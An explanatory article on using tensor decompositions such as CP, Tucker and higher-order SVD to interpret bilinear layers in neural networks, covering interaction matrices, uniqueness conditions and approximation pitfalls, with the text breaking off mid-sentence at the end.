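# Tensor decompositions for interpreting multiplicative interactions in neural networks

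## What is a multiplicative interaction, and how does it become a tensor?

Training sets a neural network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network's activations are the numbers it computes from each input, so they change with the input. Most of the arithmetic consists of weighted sums, in which a layer multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds the results. A multiplicative interaction instead multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

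In a weighted sum such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, increasing x₁ by 1 always adds 3 to the result. In the product x₁x₂, the same increase adds x₂, so x₂ determines the size and sign of x₁'s effect.

The idea is old. Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015), in *Gated networks*, surveyed networks that multiply the outputs of at least two neurons, which researchers first used to learn how two inputs relate, such as the pixels of two images. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, pointed out that the same operation sits inside many newer designs, among them gating and attention, and wrote its general form for two inputs x and z:

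f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

Here U and V are matrices and b is a vector, but W is a third-order tensor, a three-way array with one number for every combination of an entry of z, an entry of x and an entry of the output. Jayakumar and colleagues proved that replacing a ReLU network's linear layers with layers of this form strictly enlarges the set of functions it can represent exactly. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero, so the graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and the network can approximate x₁x₂ but never equal it across a region. They also found that summation was easier for the ordinary network, so multiplication doesn't help with every task.

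The three-way array interested interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. If one array holds everything a layer does, it should be possible to study the layer from its weights alone, without running it on a dataset, which is called weight-based interpretability. Mathematicians have also long had ways to split such arrays into simpler parts, the best known being CP and Tucker decomposition.

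### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream and adds its result back in.

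Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads scores every permitted pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a linear map of one token's vector (the query) and a linear map of the other's (the key). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of linearly transformed token vectors. The score is already a multiplicative interaction because the query and key both depend on the input.

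The other sort is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each token's vector separately. In its ordinary form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, or hidden units. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

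Many current models use a gated linear unit (GLU) in place of the ordinary MLP. It computes two linear maps of the input, usually passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the two element by element:

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ stands for element-by-element multiplication, σ for the activation function, and P for the matrix that maps the hidden units back to the residual stream. In the original GLU, σ was the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other activation functions. The variant called SwiGLU uses the Swish function, z · sigmoid(z), which stays near zero for very negative z and approaches z for large positive z. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

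A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for examining a transformer and is separate from the transformer itself. An autoencoder is a model that reconstructs its own input through a bottleneck. According to *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), this forces the model to capture structure in the data. An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large dictionary of directions that it learns from examples. People can often name what a feature is active on, such as negations or French text. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that these dictionaries describe which features are present but do not explain how the layer's weights formed them.

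### Why an activation function hides the weights

A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a weight of 1 on x₁, but the effect of x₁ on the output also depends on x₂. If x₂ is 5, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If x₂ is −5, the same change has no effect, because the sum stays negative and the output stays at 0.

The problem gets worse with more neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes how each first-layer ReLU neuron splits the input space with a flat boundary and is active on one side of it and inactive on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions. Within each region, the network is a linear map plus a constant, as *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains, so we can read the weights directly there. But each region has its own map, the number of regions grows very fast with the number of neurons,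 and to find an input's region we have to compute which neurons it turns on.

Lee Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) describes the same difficulty as a circularity. The hidden layer can be written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros marking which neurons are on. To explain the layer, we would like to know how m(x) arises from the input. But for a general activation function, the only way to get m(x) is to divide each neuron's value after the activation by its value before, which already requires the nonlinear computation we want to explain. This is roughly why interpretability researchers, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), had treated MLPs as irreducible components.

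### The bilinear layer and its weight tensor

Now take a GLU and delete the activation function. What remains is the bilinear layer:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Shazeer traces the name "bilinear" to Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced GLUs in 2016 and credited the version without activation to Mnih and Hinton's 2007 work. The name can mislead because the layer as a whole is quadratic in its input x. The product is bilinear because it is linear in each factor separately, but the same x goes into both factors, so doubling x quadruples the output.

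The weight tensor comes from multiplying out the brackets. Hidden unit a is the product of two weighted sums:

hₐ = (Σᵢ wₐᵢ xᵢ)(Σⱼ vₐⱼ xⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The right-hand side runs over all pairs of inputs, and each pair's product xᵢxⱼ has a fixed coefficient. Output k is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weights pₖₐ. Substituting and changing the order of summation gives:

yₖ = Σₐ pₖₐ hₐ = Σᵢⱼ (Σₐ pₖₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ) xᵢ xⱼ

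The bracket contains only weights. Give it the name Bₖᵢⱼ, and the whole layer becomes

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₖₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ.

B is the weight tensor, and its entry Bₖᵢⱼ is how strongly the pair of inputs i and j contributes to output k. The derivation is exact and does not depend on data. If we applied an activation function to Vx, the second bracket would not be a plain sum, so we could not pull the weights out in front.

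The tensor can be much larger than the layer it came from. In one of the small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each MLP layer has 2,048 hidden units. The three matrices of such a layer hold about 3.1 million weights, while its tensor has 512³ entries, or about 134 million. The tensor makes every pairwise effect explicit, but much of it is redundant. One seldom needs to write B out in full, because the three matrices already store it compactly.

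### The interaction matrix, and why half of it is idle

People usually want to explain one thing at a time: why an image classifier favours the digit 3, say, or what makes a particular SAE feature active. Each of these corresponds to a direction u in the output space, and the quantity of interest is how far the output y points along u, which is Σₖ uₖyₖ. Adding up the slices of the tensor with the weights uₖ gives a single square matrix Q, the interaction matrix for u:

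Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ uₖ Bₖᵢⱼ, so that Σₖ uₖyₖ = xᵀQx

This is a large simplification, because a square matrix is far more familiar than a three-way array and still contains everything the layer contributes to that direction.

Part of Q does no work, however. The products x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, so the entries Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ multiply the same thing and only their sum can matter. To separate what counts from what does not, write Q as a symmetric part plus an antisymmetric part:

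Q = ½(Q + Qᵀ) + ½(Q − Qᵀ)

The second part, A, changes sign when transposed, so Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, which gives xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative, so the antisymmetric part contributes nothing for any input x, and replacing Q with its symmetric part doesn't change the layer's output.

The layer's outputs, by contrast, fully determine the symmetric part. An input that is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere gives the diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ. Setting position j to 1 as well increases the output by Qⱼⱼ + 2Qᵢⱼ, and since Qⱼⱼ can be found in the same way as Qᵢᵢ, this gives the off-diagonal entry Qᵢⱼ. Two layers that agree on all inputs must therefore have the same symmetric matrix for every output direction. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this result,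 that for polynomials of any degree, symmetrised tensors are equal exactly when the functions are. Symmetric matrices also have real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which makes eigendecomposition the natural next tool.

### A layer that computes x₁x₂

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, one output and one hidden unit. Let W be the row (1, 0), V the row (0, 1) and P the number 1. Then Wx = x₁, Vx = x₂, and the layer outputs x₁x₂.

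Its interaction matrix, read straight off the weights, has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The symmetric part splits that 1 evenly between the two off-diagonal positions:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |

With x = (3, 4), the two entries of ½ give ½·3·4 + ½·4·3 = 12, the product of the inputs. The discarded antisymmetric part has ½ in the top right and −½ in the bottom left, and gives 6 − 6 = 0. The symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal because neither input has any effect by itself.

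Quite different weights can do the same job. Take two hidden units, the first squaring (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the second squaring (x₁ − x₂)/2, and let P subtract the second from the first. For the input (3, 4) that is 12.25 − 0.25, again 12. Someone comparing the two sets of weights would see a single unit that multiplies two separate inputs in one case, and in the other a pair of units that each square a mixture. The symmetric interaction matrix is the same table in both. So it belongs to the function, whereas the division into hidden units is partly an accident of how the layer stores it. The matrix does not, however, settle which description a person should prefer: "the product of x₁ and x₂" and "the squared sum minus the squared difference" are both exact, and most people would find the first one clearer. (The eigendecomposition of this matrix yields the second.)

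### Biases

Many layers also add constants, called biases, to their linear maps. With biases b and c, the hidden layer multiplies out to

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx ⊙ Vx) + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + (b ⊙ c)

Pearce and colleagues call the three terms interaction, linear and constant. The linear term arises because each bias multiplies the other linear map, whereas in an ordinary layer a bias only shifts the result before the activation.

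No new algebra is necessary. Append a constant 1 to the input, and the biases become one more column of W and of V. For the toy layer (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 5), which equals x₁x₂ + 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 10, the symmetric interaction matrix gains a row and a column:

| | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 1 | 10 |

The new edges hold the linear effects, split in half like everything else off the diagonal, and the corner holds the constant.

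Without biases, each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so the layer returns the same output for x and −x. This is less limiting in a transformer, where the residual stream carries x past the layer unchanged. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not hurt performance. They found linear structure important for some toy tasks, but report that even on those tasks, training often failed to use the flexibility that biases offer.

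### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey's May 2023 note introduced interpretability researchers to the bilinear layer. Its argument starts from Elhage and colleagues' analysis of transformers without MLP layers. Their main step was to multiply out the network's layers, which turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output. In a one-layer model, one path runs directly from the current token to the prediction, and it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds a path from an earlier token to the prediction, and researchers can study each path separately. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues used the same approach to find induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

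The expansion can't continue through MLP layers, because an activation function can't be multiplied out. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness of their work. They thought one could understand less than a third of the parameters without the MLPs, because only a third lie outside them and many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

The expansion can continue through a bilinear MLP. After one attention layer, the residual stream is a sum, r = e + h₁ + h₂ + …, where e is the current token's embedding and each h is the output of one head. The MLP multiplies two linear maps of r, so its output expands into a sum of terms, one for each ordered pair of these sources. One term pairs e with itself, others pair e with a head's output, and the rest pair heads with heads. A term that pairs e with a head could, for instance, detect that the current token is "York" and the previous one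 was "New". With 12 heads there are 13 sources, which give 169 ordered pairs, or 91 if we use symmetry to combine each pair with its reverse.

The same holds if one splits the input into features instead of sources. Sharkey grades layers by how their inputs combine. In a linear layer, features do not interact. In a bilinear layer, the output is a sum over pairs of features, however many are active, and each pair's effect follows from the weights and the two features' strengths. For example, 30 active features make 465 distinct pairs, counting each feature with itself. In a standard MLP, the effect of any feature may depend on all the others jointly, so the output cannot be written as such a sum. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂ in both the product and the ReLU neuron, so the main difference between them is whether the output can be written as a sum over pairs.

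A discussion under *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* compares how bilinear and ReLU layers respond to a "steering vector", a fixed vector that researchers sometimes add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A bilinear layer's new output is the sum of the original output, a term for the steering vector alone and a cross term, all calculable from the weights. With ReLU, one cannot tell in advance which neurons the added vector will switch on or off.

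Sharkey also expressed a larger hope, labelled speculative, that one could understand how a layer constructs features from a smaller set of ingredients without listing every feature, just as one can understand a program without listing every run of it. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The number might even be exponential in the number of neurons, in which case listing them all would be infeasible. The approach depends on finding good ingredients, but a linear map singles out no particular set of directions. Sharkey concedes that the choice of directions "will always be somewhat arbitrary" and suggests several candidates without choosing between them.

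The note derives the expression for a one-layer transformer and contains no experiments. It leaves deeper transformers to the reader as "lengthy exercises", although each additional quadratic layer doubles the degree of the polynomial and increases the number of terms. The expansion keeps softmax, so it takes the attention patterns as given. Sharkey relied on Shazeer's finding that bilinear layers performed better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU layers, in models that Sharkey estimated had about 120 million parameters. Sharkey said that larger scales remained to be tested, and called it "ultimately an empirical question" whether anyone would find something intelligible in the tensor of a trained layer.

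Pearce and colleagues took up that question the following year, and others have since extended the work to deeper networks and to attention, but the literature is still small. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, found only "a handful of very recent works" that make this structure the object of interpretability analysis. The two recurring questions are whether decomposing the tensor explains anything and how a network must be restricted to make exact decomposition possible. Rewriting 3 million weights as 134 million coefficients describes the network exactly but doesn't help a reader understand it, so decomposition is useful only if the tensors of trained networks break into parts that are few enough, and meaningful enough, for a person to follow. The exact algebra also requires a network built only from operations that a weight tensor can express,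 which excludes the SwiGLU layers and softmax attention in common use. Researchers therefore have to train a different network or approximate an existing one.

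## What do CP, Tucker and higher-order SVD find, and when is the answer unique?

Methods for decomposing a weight tensor differ in the kind of components they produce and in how much freedom the analyst has in choosing them. In the simplest case, a single output direction, the tensor reduces to one symmetric interaction matrix Q.

### Eigendecomposition: one output direction at a time

An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q rescales without turning, so that Qv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, and it can be negative. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, and these rebuild the matrix:

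Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, so that xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term, or component, projects the input onto vᵢ, squares the result and multiplies it by λᵢ. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so Pearce and colleagues could treat each one's contribution to the output separately. Because the projection is squared, inputs along vᵢ and −vᵢ have the same effect, and only the sign of λᵢ determines whether the term raises or lowers the output.

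The layer that computes x₁x₂ has an interaction matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Putting these into the formula gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

So the eigendecomposition returns a difference of two squares even if the trained layer has a single hidden unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂.

Standard software computes eigendecompositions quickly and reliably. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are the r largest in magnitude gives the closest rank-r matrix to Q, by the Eckart–Young theorem. De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that this theorem has no general counterpart for three-way arrays.

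The method has two drawbacks. It handles each output direction separately, so a layer with 512 outputs yields up to 512 lists of 512 eigenvectors, and nothing makes a direction in one list reappear in another. It also forces the directions to be perpendicular. Take the output x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², which a layer could build from two squaring units, one reading x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂. The eigendecomposition gives roughly

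2.62(0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂)² + 0.38(0.53x₁ − 0.85x₂)²

This equals the original output, but the layer uses neither direction. Networks that store more features than they have dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular, so the restriction matters in practice.

### CP, Tucker and block terms: the whole tensor at once

The smallest building block of a three-way array is a rank-one tensor a ⊗ b ⊗ c, the outer product of three vectors, whose entry at position (k, i, j) is aₖbᵢcⱼ. As a piece of a bilinear layer, it computes two weighted sums of the input, b·x and c·x, multiplies them, and writes the product along the output direction a. The CP decomposition is a sum of R such terms:

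Bₖᵢⱼ ≈ Σᵣ aₖᵣ bᵢᵣ cⱼᵣ, with r running from 1 to R

The vectors needn't be perpendicular, and R can exceed the width of the layer. The smallest R that makes the formula exact is the rank of the tensor, an idea that de Silva and Lim trace to Frank Hitchcock's 1927 work. The usual way to compute a CP decomposition is alternating least squares, which holds two of the three sets of vectors fixed, solves for the third, and cycles through the sets until the fit stops improving. Different starting points can lead to different results.

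The Tucker decomposition keeps a separate list of directions for each axis and a small core tensor C that joins them:

Bₖᵢⱼ ≈ Σᵣₛₜ Cᵣₛₜ Lₖᵣ Mᵢₛ Nⱼₜ

The columns of L are output directions, and those of M and N are input directions. The entry Cᵣₛₜ measures how strongly input directions s and t together drive output direction r. Any direction may interact with any other, so a component is a set of subspaces plus a table of interaction strengths. With 50 directions on each axis, the table has 125,000 entries, compared with 134 million for a 512-wide layer, but that is still a lot to inspect.

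Higher-order SVD is the standard way to obtain a Tucker decomposition. The ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by strength, with perpendicular directions on each side. HOSVD flattens the tensor into a matrix once for each axis, takes the SVD of each matrix, and uses the resulting directions as L, M and N. Pearce and colleagues used a shorter version, which they tried on a digit classifier. They merged the two input axes and took one SVD, so that

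B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ qᵢ

Here uᵢ is an output direction, σᵢ is its strength, and qᵢ is an interaction matrix that can be eigendecomposed. The decomposition provides the output directions, so we don't have to choose one in advance.

*Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms* (De Lathauwer, 2008) introduced block-term decompositions, which are sums of small Tucker decompositions. Tucker is the special case with one block, and CP is the special case where every core is a single number. A component can be a small group of directions that interact with one another, which suits a feature that needs two dimensions.

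### Why uniqueness matters

Suppose an analyst finds direction b in an exact decomposition of a layer's weights and reports that the layer responds to b. If another, equally short exact decomposition does not contain b, the report describes the analyst's choice of decomposition and not the network. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan trace this worry back at least to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on intelligence tests in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*.

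A matrix M of people's scores on different tests can be factored as M = UVᵀ, where U holds each person's abilities and V holds the abilities each test requires. But M also equals (US)(S⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix S, so mixtures of the original abilities fit the scores equally well. The factorisation of a matrix of rank two or more is therefore never unique without an added condition, such as the perpendicularity that the SVD imposes.

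Tucker has this freedom on every axis. Tarasov and colleagues note that multiplying a factor matrix by any invertible S and putting S⁻¹ into the core gives the same tensor. Requiring perpendicular columns restricts S to rotations and reflections but doesn't remove the freedom. They conclude that the Tucker vectors and core entries "are not directly interpretable". However, de Silva and Lim's analysis shows that the tensor determines the span of each factor matrix when the decomposition is exact and of minimal size. Tucker can therefore identify which part of the input space a layer uses, but not which directions within it are meaningful.

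A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the methods differ:

y₁ = x₁² + x₂²
y₂ = x₁² − x₂²

The interaction matrix of y₁ is the identity. Both of its eigenvalues are 1, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as its eigenvectors. For example, if u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, then y₁ = x₁² + x₂² = u² + v². The first slice alone gives no reason to prefer x₁ and x₂ to u and v.

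HOSVD doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Flattening the tensor along the first input axis gives one row per input, (1, 0, 1, 0) for x₁ and (0, 1, 0, −1) for x₂. The rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the two singular values are equal and every perpendicular pair of input directions is again equally valid. In Pearce and colleagues' shorter version, the two output directions are tied as well. If the software happens to return y₁ as an output direction, its matrix is the identity and the original ambiguity returns.

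CP does settle it. The tensor is the sum of two terms:

B = (1, 1) ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + (1, −1) ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the directions of x₁ and x₂. The first term adds x₁² to both outputs, and the second adds x₂² to y₁ and subtracts it from y₂. In the rotated directions, y₁ is still a sum of two squares, but y₂ becomes 2uv, the product of two different directions, so a CP decomposition that uses u and v needs more than two terms. A two-term decomposition must use the same two input directions for both outputs, and only the directions of x₁ and x₂ work for both.

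The eigendecomposition of y₂ alone would also return x₁ and x₂, since its eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are different, though it can return only perpendicular directions. If the second squaring unit read x₁ + x₂ instead of x₂, CP would still recover both directions, but neither slice's eigenvectors would match them.

### Kruskal's condition

The same reasoning applies to larger tensors. Slice k of the tensor is F Dₖ Gᵀ, where the columns of F are the vectors bᵣ, the columns of G are the vectors cᵣ, and Dₖ is a diagonal matrix holding the k-th entries of the vectors aᵣ. Mixing the columns of F with some matrix S gives another CP decomposition only if every Dₖ stays diagonal at once. If the slices differ enough, only reordering and rescaling the columns can do that.

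When F and G are invertible, this reasoning is also an algorithm, which Bhargava and colleagues attribute to Robert Jennrich. Dividing one slice by another gives

B₂B₁⁻¹ = F D₂D₁⁻¹ F⁻¹

The columns of F are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and they are unique up to scale if the eigenvalues differ. In the example, B₁ is the identity and B₂ has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, so the eigenvectors are the directions of x₁ and x₂.

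Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known general condition in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k columns is linearly independent. A matrix with two parallel columns has a k-rank of 1, however many other columns it has. ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, state the condition for a three-way array with R terms, which in symbols is

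k(a) + k(b) + k(c) ≥ 2R + 2

If the condition holds, the rank is exactly R and the decomposition is unique, except that the terms can be reordered and a scale factor can be moved from one vector of a term to another. For the two-output layer, all three k-ranks are 2, and their sum, 2 + 2 + 2, equals the required 2·2 + 2. With y₁ alone, the output vectors are single numbers with a k-rank of 1, the sum drops to 5, and the decomposition is no longer unique.

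The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a tensor that fails it may still have only one decomposition. Bhargava and colleagues note that it is also tight, which means that some tensors satisfying a weaker inequality of the same form have several decompositions.

### The hidden layer is already a CP decomposition

Multiplying out a bilinear layer gave its weight tensor as Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₖₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ, which is the CP formula with different letters. Each hidden unit is one rank-one term that reads the directions wₐ and vₐ and writes along column a of P. The weights of a bilinear layer therefore already give an exact CP decomposition, with one term per hidden unit. This raises the question of why we would look for any other decomposition.

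Kruskal's condition doesn't support that for a layer of realistic shape. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions, no k-rank can exceed 512, so the left side is at most 1,536 and the condition can hold only if R is at most 767. The small language models of Pearce and colleagues had 2,048 hidden units. Widening the hidden layer increases the right side, but the left side still can't exceed 1,536.

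Results on generic tensors cover much higher ranks. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved that when the dimensions are powers of two, the general tensor of rank R has a unique decomposition if R is at most a quarter of the product of the two smallest dimensions. At 512 × 512 × 512 this allows up to 65,536 terms, 32 times as many as the layer's 2,048. They also cite a result of Strassen and Lickteig which implies that the general tensor of this size has rank 87,496. A trained layer's tensor therefore has far lower rank than a general tensor of its shape, and its rank is well within the range where decompositions are normally unique.

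Chiantini and Ottaviani work with complex numbers, but their result also applies to real decompositions. Every real decomposition is also a complex one, so if no other complex decomposition exists, no other real one does. The restriction to "general" tensors matters more. It means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would avoid them with probability one, but trained weights are not drawn at random. Training could well make several units write along the same output direction or read the same input direction, and the exceptions consist of such coincidences.

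Much less is known about specific tensors. *Identifiability of rank-3 tensors* (2020) describes generic results as an indication of how a particular tensor of the same rank behaves, and completes the classification of every individual case for ranks 2 and 3. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) gives uniqueness conditions that can be checked on a given tensor when none of the three factor matrices has linearly independent columns. That is the case for every layer with more hidden units than input and output dimensions.

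### What symmetrisation takes away

The generic theorem concerns B, but the layer's outputs determine only the symmetrised version of B. Swapping wₐ and vₐ in one hidden unit changes B but not the function, so with 2,048 units, up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ such tensors give the same function. These swaps don't change how a person would interpret each product, but they mean that showing B's decomposition is unique doesn't establish uniqueness for the function.

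In the symmetrised tensor, moreover, a hidden unit is no longer a rank-one term. It becomes pₐ ⊗ ½(wₐ ⊗ vₐ + vₐ ⊗ wₐ), which has rank 2 unless wₐ and vₐ are parallel. One can write it as a difference of two squares, and in endlessly many ways, because for every nonzero number t

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((tw + v/t)·x)² − ¼((tw − v/t)·x)²

For x₁x₂, t = 1 gives the squared sum and difference from before. Taking t = 2 gives ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)², which for the input (3, 4) is 16 − 4 = 12, the correct product. The eigendecomposition gives t = 1 only because the two directions are perpendicular at that value. A full CP decomposition of the symmetrised layer into 4,096 squares would have one such free number for every hidden unit. Kruskal's condition can't rule out this freedom, because both squares of a unit write along the same output direction, so the output factor has k-rank 1.

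One way around the problem is to train a layer with W = V. Each hidden unit then squares a single weighted sum, so it stays rank-one after symmetrisation. Such a layer can still represent every quadratic function, though it needs two units for a product like x₁x₂.

The other is to treat the product as the component, rather than the squares inside it. A product of two weighted sums determines both sums, apart from scale and order, so the free number t disappears. Uniqueness then depends on whether two different sets of these products, which are block terms, can add up to the same symmetrised tensor. De Lathauwer derived uniqueness conditions for several types of block, but Chiantini and Ottaviani's theorem does not cover sums of this kind.

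The symmetrised layer consists of one symmetric matrix per output, all in the same variables. These matrices can be decomposed simultaneously into squares, but *On complex and real identifiability of tensors* (2018) reports that mathematicians do not have a complete list of the shapes for which a typical tensor has a unique minimal decomposition of this kind. A trained layer has far fewer terms than a typical tensor of its shape, which makes uniqueness more likely. The hidden units are therefore a strong but unproven candidate for the layer's own components.

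Even if the decomposition were proved unique, 2,048 products would be hard to read. Most people who decompose a layer hope for fewer components than it has hidden units, and would accept a small error to get them.

### Finding a shorter decomposition

*Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) showed that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard over the real numbers, so a fast method that worked for every tensor would also solve a huge class of problems with no known fast method. The proof extends a 1990 construction by Johan Håstad that turns a logical formula with n variables and m clauses into a tensor whose rank is at most 4n + 2m exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Finding the single rank-one term that best approximates a tensor is also NP-hard, even for fully symmetric tensors.

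These hardness results are for the worst case. Bhargava and colleagues note that nobody knows whether decomposition is still hard for tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, and they give the first algorithm that provably decomposes all such tensors. Its running time is polynomial when the smallest of the three k-ranks is bounded, but can otherwise grow exponentially with that k-rank.

They also list efficient methods for easier tensors. The best one for generic tensors of width n approaches rank 2n. At width 512 that is 1,024, half the hidden width of Pearce and colleagues' layers. For components drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, another method reaches a rank of about n^1.5, or roughly 11,600 at the same width, ignoring logarithmic factors. Trained weights fit neither assumption exactly, so in practice people run alternating least squares or gradient descent and can't rule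 out a shorter decomposition.

The other obstacle would remain with unlimited computing power. Consider a layer with the outputs

y₁ = 2x₁x₂
y₂ = x₁²

Two hidden units are enough to compute it, one multiplying x₁ by 2x₂ and the other squaring x₁. Its symmetrised tensor, however, is

e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₂ + e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁

de Silva and Lim prove that this tensor has rank 3 and that tensors of rank 2 come as close to it as one likes. The approximation uses the idea of a derivative, taking the difference of two nearly equal squares and magnifying it. For a large number n, let one unit compute (x₁ + x₂/n)² and write it along (n, 1), and let the other compute x₁² and write it along (−n, 0). The outputs are then

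y₁ = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n
y₂ = x₁² + 2x₁x₂/n + x₂²/n²

The errors vanish as n grows. For the input (3, 4), where the exact outputs are 24 and 9, the two units contribute as follows:

| n | first unit's part of y₁ | second unit's part of y₁ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115.6 | −90 | 25.6 | 11.56 |
| 100 | 924.16 | −900 | 24.16 | 9.24 |
| 1,000 | 9,024.016 | −9,000 | 24.016 | 9.02 |

The tensor has no best rank-2 approximation, because increasing n always improves the approximation but no finite n gives the exact tensor. Its border rank, the smallest number of rank-one terms that can approximate it arbitrarily closely, is 2. An algorithm fitting two components will keep increasing their weights until it is stopped. The result would badly mislead anyone interpreting the layer, because the two very large components respond to almost the same direction and nearly cancel, and neither corresponds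 to anything the layer does.

The same problem occurs with many other tensors. de Silva and Lim prove that whenever tensors of some rank converge to one of higher rank, at least two of the coefficients must grow without limit. They also show that the three-way arrays without a best rank-2 approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen array has a nonzero probability of being one. Among 2 × 2 × 2 arrays, no tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation. Symmetrised layers are only a small subset of all arrays, so the volume result doesn't directly apply to them, but the example above shows that they can also lack a best low-rank approximation.

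Every tensor has a best Tucker approximation with a given number of directions per axis, because these numbers are ranks of ordinary matrices. However, Tucker does not determine the directions uniquely. CP often does, but a best CP approximation may not exist.

According to Tarasov and colleagues, practitioners often keep CP fits stable by requiring the factors to be non-negative, perpendicular or sparse, which can also make uniqueness easier to obtain. Penalizing large weights also works, because it guarantees that a best fit exists. In the example, the penalty would stop n at some finite value. The penalty strength the analyst chose would determine that value, and therefore the first component's input direction, x₁ + x₂/n.

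## What has been found inside trained bilinear layers?

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on images and text and decomposed their weights. They relied mainly on eigendecomposition, applied to one output direction at a time. An eigendecomposition always exists, but it forces the input directions to be perpendicular. They did not fit CP decompositions, for which a best fit may not exist. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same five authors, describes a first round of these experiments on simpler models.

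### Three ways into a layer

The right method depends on what the analyst already knows about the layer. Sometimes the analyst has meaningful directions on both sides, for instance from one SAE for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. Let fₛ be the direction of input feature s, and let eᵣ be the direction that the output SAE uses to detect output feature r. Rewriting the weight tensor in these terms gives

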